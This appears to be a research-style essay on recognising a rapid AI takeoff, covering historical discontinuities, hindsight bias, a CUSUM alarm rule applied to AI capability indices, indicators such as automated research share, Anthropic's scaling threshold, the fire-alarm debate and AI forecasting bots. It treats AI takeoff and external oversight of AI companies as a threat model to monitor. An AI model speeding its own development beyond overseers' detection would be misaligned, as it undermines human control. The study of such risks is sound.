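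The counts also depend on how researchers extend the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, points out that warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

Some jumps were predictable from a different measurement. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s. The record for crossing times gave no warning of a sudden leap in how fast a weapon could cross the ocean, but Grace notes that anyone who watched rockets improve could have forecast one.

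These base rates are only an indirect guide to an AI takeoff. If AI progress doubles in speed for a year, it gains one extra year, far short of the ten that AI Impacts requires. The two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years or more, although the image-recognition comparison used only two years of earlier data. Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant, and the survey includes several. For example, the highest temperature at which a material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a discovery in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

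### How hindsight changes the evidence

People who know how an event ended also tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes experiments in which students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students also read a sentence saying how the event ended. Fischhoff assigned these endings at random, so most were false. All the students then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

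In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. If a forecaster reasonably gave a disaster a 20% chance, doubling the odds would make it seem afterwards to have had a 33% chance.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7 if they believed the British had won, 4.1 if they believed the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 if they had not been told the ending. A historian who estimates a likelihood ratio years later can easily make the same mistake.

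Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as they would have without knowing it, the average effect was still 9.2 points.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to predict the outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they believed had happened, 67% of students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had when asked after two weeks, and 84% did when asked after three to six months.

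FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 study. One with 890 participants succeeded, but two less prominent attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Researchers have nevertheless found hindsight bias in many other settings. The best protection against it is to record probabilities with their dates when forecasts are made, because nobody then has to remember or reconstruct them.

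### Who was early more than once?

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci is one of the few people known for early warnings in two of these cases. In February 2020 Tufekci wrote that people had a civic duty to prepare for the coronavirus. In 2014 Tufekci had given a similar warning about Ebola and quoted the projection of a million cases.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued that the Ebola article was not a failed prediction, because Tufekci's point was that the outbreak might become a catastrophe and people should prepare. Such warnings are worth heeding. If a disaster has a 5% chance and preparation is cheap, people should prepare even though no disaster will follow 19 out of 20 such warnings. But the two warnings don't show an ability to tell which outbreaks will become disasters, and Alexander didn't claim that they did.

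A group can also be early because it generally expects fast change. That may be why the experts in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on green hydrogen.

The best evidence of lasting forecasting skill comes from superforecasters. Kokotajlo reports that about 70% kept their status from one year to the next. Yet their consistent skill on ordinary questions did not make them early on COVID-19 in March 2020 or on AI in 2022.

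Warning early about two real disasters is weak evidence of skill. Suppose a skilled forecaster warns about 80% of real disasters and 10% of scares that come to nothing, while an alarmist warns about 90% of both. The skilled forecaster has a 64% chance of warning about two real disasters, and the alarmist has an 81% chance. Two successes are therefore slight evidence that the person is an alarmist rather than a skilled forecaster.

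Two scares that came to nothing are much more informative, because the skilled forecaster has an 81% chance of staying calm through both and the alarmist has a 1% chance. To identify people who are good at early warning, researchers would need dated forecasts those people made during outbreaks, protests and market scares that most people have forgotten.

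## Recognising a rapid AI takeoff while it is happening

Anyone watching for an AI takeoff has to decide how much evidence to wait for. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays detection. A statistical rule called cumulative sum (CUSUM) makes this trade-off explicit. Factories have long used it to detect when a machine starts producing faulty parts.

### A running total of the evidence

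Each month, the observer works out the likelihood ratio of the latest data and takes its logarithm. The result is positive if the data fit a change better than no change, and negative if they fit a change worse. The observer adds this result to a running total, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios, and resets the total to zero if it falls below zero. If the total reaches a level the observer chose beforehand, the observer concludes that a change has begun.

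Suppose an index of AI capabilities has been rising by 15 points a year, then starts rising by 29. These figures are realistic. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and METR estimated that growth in Anthropic's version of the index had recently sped up by a factor of 1.9.

Monthly growth in this example goes from 1.25 points to 2.42, a difference of 1.17, and the midpoint is 1.83. If random errors follow a bell curve, the formula is:

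log likelihood ratio = 1.17 × (this month's rise − 1.83) / noise²

The noise is the typical size (standard deviation) of the random error in a month's rise. In the invented series below, the noise is 1 point, the alarm level is 3.1, and growth speeds up at the start of month 4.

| Month | Rise in index | Log likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −1.09 | 0 (reset) |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
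| 3 | 1.1 | −0.86 | 0 (reset) |
| 4 | 2.9 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −0.04 | 1.21 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 2.57 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 0.19 | 2.76 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.78 | 3.54 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fifth month of faster growth. Without resets, the rule would take much longer to raise the alarm after a long quiet period. Two years of ordinary growth would lower the total to about −16, and two years of faster growth would only bring it back to zero.

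The next table gives approximate averages for different alarm levels.

| Noise | Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.1 | 10 years | 5 months |
| 1 point | 4.8 | over 50 years | 7–8 months |
| 2 points | 2.5 | 10 years | 13 months |
| 2 points | 4.8 | over 100 years | 26–28 months |

The level of 4.8 is the natural logarithm of 120, the number of months in ten years. It guarantees that false alarms will come no more than once in ten years on average, whatever the noise. They actually come far less often, so an observer who can accept one false alarm a decade should use the lower levels.

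Noise matters more than the choice of level. Doubling it makes each month's evidence only a quarter as strong on average.

### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the observer knows the old rate, the new rate and the noise, that a new figure arrives every month, and that errors are independent from month to month, none of which is quite true of AI.

Epoch AI's 90% intervals for leading models' scores are about 3 to 7 points wide, which implies typical errors of roughly 1 to 2 points in a model's score, not in the monthly rise. If one score is 2 points too high, that month's rise looks too large and the next one too small. The leading score may also stay flat for months and then jump when a company releases a new model.

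The change may also be smaller than the observer expects. If growth rises only to 21 points a year, in line with METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times, detection under the same rule takes about 18 months with 1 point of noise and 35 months with 2 points.

A single jump can trigger the alarm even if growth then returns to its old rate. Anthropic calculated that Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. With 1 point of noise, a jump that size would trigger the alarm immediately, and the observer would have to keep measuring to find out whether the growth rate had changed.

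A gradual acceleration is harder to detect than a sudden one. Suppose growth starts at 15 points a year and the rate doubles smoothly over 12 months. With the alarm set for 1 point of noise, the total stays at zero for six months and reaches 3.1 only in month 13, even if the data follow this curve exactly. If growth instead jumped straight to 29 points a year, the total would reach 3.1 in month 5.

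Once growth is well above the old rate, further acceleration lets the observer detect the change sooner. With the alarm set for 2 points of noise and data that followed a sudden change exactly, the alarm would go off in month 15 if growth then stayed at 29 points a year, but in month 8 if the rate kept doubling every year. With continued doubling, the observer would have less time to respond, because progress would already be much faster.

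Detecting an acceleration also doesn't show whether it will continue. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. Three measures showed clear acceleration, and a pair of straight lines fitted those three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves that keep accelerating also fitted individual measures well. The data were therefore consistent with both a single, completed shift to faster progress and the early part of a takeoff.

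It can take a long time to establish when growth sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, using data that include a model released 19 months later. That gap is in line with the table's delays for noisy data, but it is not a measurement of how long detection took, because Epoch AI may have had enough evidence earlier and many people had already noticed that reasoning models were improving quickly.

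### What to measure

No available indicator is at once early, informative and public.

| Indicator | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Combines many tests | Outsiders can't score unreleased models |
| Time horizon | Easy to understand | Evaluators run out of long tasks |
| Staff reports of speed-up | Early | People judge their own productivity badly |
| Share of research automated | Close to the cause of a takeoff | Mostly confidential and hard to define |
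| Revenue | Hard to fake | Depends on customers, and on which companies are growing |

A capability index is hard to max out because its makers can add harder tests, but outsiders can only include models that companies have released. Most of the tests have answers that a computer can check, and companies train their models heavily on tasks like that. The one measure in Epoch AI's analysis that showed no acceleration gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. This may mean that progress was slower on less familiar kinds of work, although the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

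Time horizons are nearing the limit of what current tests can measure. When the record was 12 hours, Fox noted in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR could not measure much longer horizons, since long tasks are expensive to create and check. Estimates therefore get noisier just when a takeoff might be starting. It is also unclear how long a horizon AI would need to automate programming. In August, Lifland and colleagues doubted that any finite horizon would necessarily be enough, and began to also base forecasts on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the assumptions for each.

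Staff at an AI company can notice a speed-up months before anyone publishes a benchmark score, but their survey answers depend heavily on the question. Redwood Research suggests defining a fourfold speed-up as one where the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and losing it but having every technical employee work four times as fast. Staff who report being "four times as productive" may be thinking only of writing code, which is just part of their job. METR criticised one Anthropic survey for its framing and coarse answer options.

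Changes in staff estimates of AI speed-up may be more reliable than the estimates themselves. In Anthropic's surveys, programmers' reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. The extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) grew from 0.25 to 3, more than three and a half doublings. If staff had overestimated the extra speed by a factor of two both times, the number of doublings would be the same. Lifland and colleagues therefore thought the trend was informative unless the bias had also been growing, which could have happened if enthusiasm for AI spread through the company.

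The share of research that AI has automated is the indicator closest to what matters, but it is easy to misread. If AI does a share *s* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Automating 50% of the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed again, although the indicator rises by only five points. Observers should therefore watch how quickly the human share shrinks. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

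Revenue is easier to verify, but it reflects what customers buy, and a company earns nothing directly by using its own AI for research. Growth in total revenue can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026, while OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten times.

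Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and multiplies its revenue by ten every year. Their combined revenue multiplies by 3.6 in the first year, 4.8 in the second and 6.7 in the third, only because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year. Forecasters should track companies separately before treating faster growth in the total as a sign of takeoff.

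The companies hold the most useful of these data. Lorica notes that even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Companies could share sensitive measurements with auditors or government officials without publishing them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would get the evidence to officials even if the company objected. Regular access would be better for early warning, since Congress is unlikely to issue a subpoena until it suspects something.

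### Anthropic's threshold

After seeing a result, people can easily persuade themselves that it was what they expected, or that it doesn't count. Setting a threshold in advance makes that harder. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

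- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its early November filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic had already met it. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. According to Brinsa, METR also thought "roughly two" would have described the August speed-up more informatively than Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

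METR's main estimate of 1.9 is too close to 2, and too uncertain, to settle whether the pace doubled. The policy's wording is also ambiguous. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, the correct comparison is with an earlier period, and the speed-up would be larger if progress was slower then. If only AI's own contribution counts towards the doubling, the figure falls to about 1.7. As Cotra describes the policy, though, AI only has to be a plausible cause of the acceleration, and METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of it easily meets that condition. nostalgebraist would have to show that AI's role was implausible, not just that a late change in training methods could explain the same scores.

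Cotra's reading is reasonable, but so is the claim that Anthropic was just short of the threshold. Nothing important changes between 1.9 and 2.0, so a better threshold would be based on probability. For example, Anthropic could promise to act once there was a 25% chance that progress had doubled. METR's findings would probably have met that condition, and nobody would have needed to prove whether the true figure was above or below 2. An outside body should also judge whether a company has crossed its threshold, since a company preparing to sell shares has a financial interest in the answer.

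METR (2025) used a higher threshold, a threefold increase in the pace of AI progress. METR reasoned that even the existing pace required investment that might be unsustainable, so a tripling could mean that AI was transforming research productivity, with effects that might soon spread through the economy. Tripling the pace would also require speeding up researchers far more than doubling it would, so a threefold threshold is better suited to triggering drastic measures than to giving early warning.

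### The fire-alarm argument

A threshold might also help people who are privately worried but don't want to be the first to say so. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would ever do this for AI.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of eight groups of three real students never reacted, even when the smoke made them cough.

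In Yudkowsky's interpretation, people try to look calm while checking how others react, and are reassured by each other's calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but when it rings everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected the signs of advanced AI to remain open to dispute. People outside the leading project don't know what its members know, and even its members can be wrong. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. Researchers also judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools. And when AI does something impressive, people often find that a simple trick was enough. In closing lines quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Yudkowsky warned that people who wait for an alarm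 will act too late to help much, or not until "it's essentially over".

Grace (2021) replied that real fire alarms don't work this way either. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sat through both smoke and a ringing alarm. Her other evidence is mostly anecdotal, such as people joking online about ignoring alarms, but it is enough to show that alarms don't reliably make people leave.

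Grace thinks fear of embarrassment slows people down but doesn't stop them from acting. Evidence accumulates, people discuss it, and a few risk looking foolish, which makes it easier for others to follow. *Beyond fire alarms* summarises her argument that people took precautions over the ozone layer, genetic engineering and nuclear weapons without any single moment when worry became acceptable. An alarm can still help, for example by giving a nervous person independent evidence to point to, and people could deliberately build one.

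Events in 2026 support Yudkowsky's view of the evidence. METR's assessment was the closest thing to an alarm, but within days people were disputing the size and cause of the acceleration. Outsiders also knew much less than people at the leading companies, as he had predicted.

Grace was closer to right about the social side. On 12 September, nearly two months before METR published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing a stock market listing that could be the largest ever. If the head of such a company could express alarm in public, doing so had become fairly acceptable without any undeniable event.

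METR's assessment may also have worked like one of Grace's ordinary alarms. Forecasters who had hesitated to rely on a company's statements, or on their own impressions, could now cite an independent investigation. But the assessment contained new evidence, so their revisions don't show how much embarrassment had held them back. The forecasters who changed their forecasts most had already been publicly worried about AI for years.

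Neither essay says much about competition, which can keep people from acting even when nobody is embarrassed to act. A company that expects its rivals to continue has a reason to continue too, however clear the warning is. Anthropic's progress sped up in the same year that its chief executive asked for a slowdown, although most of METR's data came from before the September appeal and can't show whether it had any effect.

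### Expecting to change one's mind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that if people expect to believe something later, they should believe it now. Someone who dismisses AI risk today, but knows they would be frightened once they saw much more capable systems, has no good reason to wait until then to worry.

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, which limits how confidently they can expect a large rise. Suppose a forecaster gives a takeoff by 2028 a 10% chance, but thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's models will raise this to 50%. Those cases alone contribute 0.4 × 50%, or 20 percentage points, to the average, so 10% is too low. In general, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

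Carlsmith adds that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards the truth. A person who thinks a takeoff is unlikely should therefore expect to become less worried over time. If they keep becoming more worried, they should suspect that they are underreacting.

The argument is correct, but forecasters often can't tell in advance which way they will move. In 2023 and 2024, forecasters of artificial general intelligence were moving their dates earlier. Anyone who expected this to continue, and so moved their own date earlier still, would have gone the wrong way in 2025. In August, Kokotajlo could not have foreseen his November revision either, since his forecasting model made such a large speed-up look very unlikely.

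Carlsmith's test is better for finding inconsistent beliefs than for predicting the next revision. A forecaster can ask how likely each possible result is and what they would believe if it came out. If those beliefs, weighted by the likelihood of each result, don't average to the current forecast, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

### Revising sooner

Dated forecasts at regular intervals make such inconsistencies easier to find and prevent forecasters from misremembering what they believed. The AI Futures Project's updates also separate changes in the evidence from changes in what a milestone would require. But the project didn't publish its second-quarter update until mid-August because its members had been busy with other work, and even a punctual quarterly forecast takes six weeks on average to reflect important news. In November the project did better, revising within five days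 of METR's assessment. Forecasters should have both a schedule and a list of events that will prompt an extra revision.

Forecasters can write down in advance how particular events would change their estimates. A Redwood Research author did this informally by stating that a true fourfold speed-up at Anthropic would radically shorten their timelines, but there was no agreed way to measure the speed-up. A more useful statement would name the source, the result and the size of the update, for example, "If an independent investigation finds that progress has sped up by at least 1.5 times, I will multiply my odds of a takeoff by 4."

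Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said AI would not score 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI was then scoring 50% to 60%. Within months, a paper reported scores of up to 70%. The prediction still held, but the researcher had a clear reason to reconsider it. Forecasters could ask themselves the same question every quarter, and their answers should include some messy, real-world tasks as well as ones that are easy to specify.

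Rewards could encourage forecasters to leave the consensus early without encouraging false alarms. For example, a sponsor could pay forecasters $1,000 for each unit by which their logarithmic score beats the consensus score on the same day. If the consensus gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster says 20%, the forecaster receives $1,386 if the event happens and pays $172 if it doesn't. On average, the forecaster gains about $140 if the true chance is 20% and loses about $94 if it is 5%.

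Payment for forecasts of takeoff itself would come too late to be much of an incentive. Sponsors could instead reward forecasts of measurements due within a few months, such as an independent evaluator's next speed-up estimate.

### AI forecasters

AI systems can check hundreds of questions every day, which makes it much cheaper to monitor events that will probably never happen. Successful bots in a Metaculus contest in late 2025 cost about $1.40 per question to run. At that price, revising forecasts for 100 takeoff indicators every day would cost about $51,000 a year.

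Forecasting bots have quickly become more accurate. Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. One team could still be somewhat better, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 is very unlikely.

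Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer comparison, and six of the top ten. Adding more bots did not help either, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, presumably because the weaker bots diluted the better ones. De Neufville reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August in the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. He works with a company that makes one of these agents, but the leaderboard is public.

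The team comparison measures accuracy at one moment on each question, so it doesn't test how fast bots respond to news. Many successful bots also limit how close to 0% or 100% their forecasts can go, which protects them from disastrous errors but would hide a rise in the risk of takeoff from 0.1% to 1%.

A bot that reads only public sources will not learn about an unreleased model sooner than a person would, and a hundred bots built on the same few language models may all misread the same report. Another problem with using bots to forecast AI is that the companies being watched make most of the leading models. People should use bots to decide what deserves a closer look, and keep some human forecasts made without them as a check.

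### Plans that still work if recognition is late

If forecasters wait to recognise a takeoff before they start preparing a response, the response could easily come too late. If detecting an acceleration takes 5 to 13 months and preparing a response takes another year, the response would be ready 17 to 25 months after the acceleration began. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, so the response would be ready between March and November 2027. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year of METR's report.

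Yudkowsky cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if people learned aliens would land in 30 years, they would start thinking about it today. Preparations that take a long time should begin before anyone is sure that a rapid takeoff is underway. Governments can hire technical staff, companies can secure their models against theft, and both can agree on what outside evaluators may inspect. Quick steps, such as halting a training run, can wait until the evidence is stronger.

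Many preparations are worth making even if forecasters disagree about how likely a takeoff is. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm in a takeoff, it is worth taking at any probability above 5%. Two readers of METR's assessment who put the chance of fast progress at 33% and 71% should therefore both support the measure.

Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it assumes more time than a takeoff in 2027 would allow, or if it has no fallback in case the takeoff doesn't happen then. A company whose safety research was due to finish in 2030 would fail the first part of this test, and one that spent its whole safety budget on an emergency in 2027 would fail the second. He had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

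Governments could also change what happens when nobody is sure whether a takeoff has begun. Under most current arrangements, development continues until someone shows that it has become dangerous, so AI keeps advancing while detection is delayed. A rule could instead require a company to show, before each major training run, that AI is not speeding up the company's research beyond an agreed limit. If the evidence were late or ambiguous, the company would have to wait. However, false alarms would hold up useful and harmless systems, and a country that adopted the rule alone might fall behind others.

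Some decisions will still depend on recognising a takeoff in time. For example, a long international halt would be so expensive that few governments would agree to one on a 5% chance of a takeoff, and the evidence that would persuade them may arrive after the halt would have been most useful.
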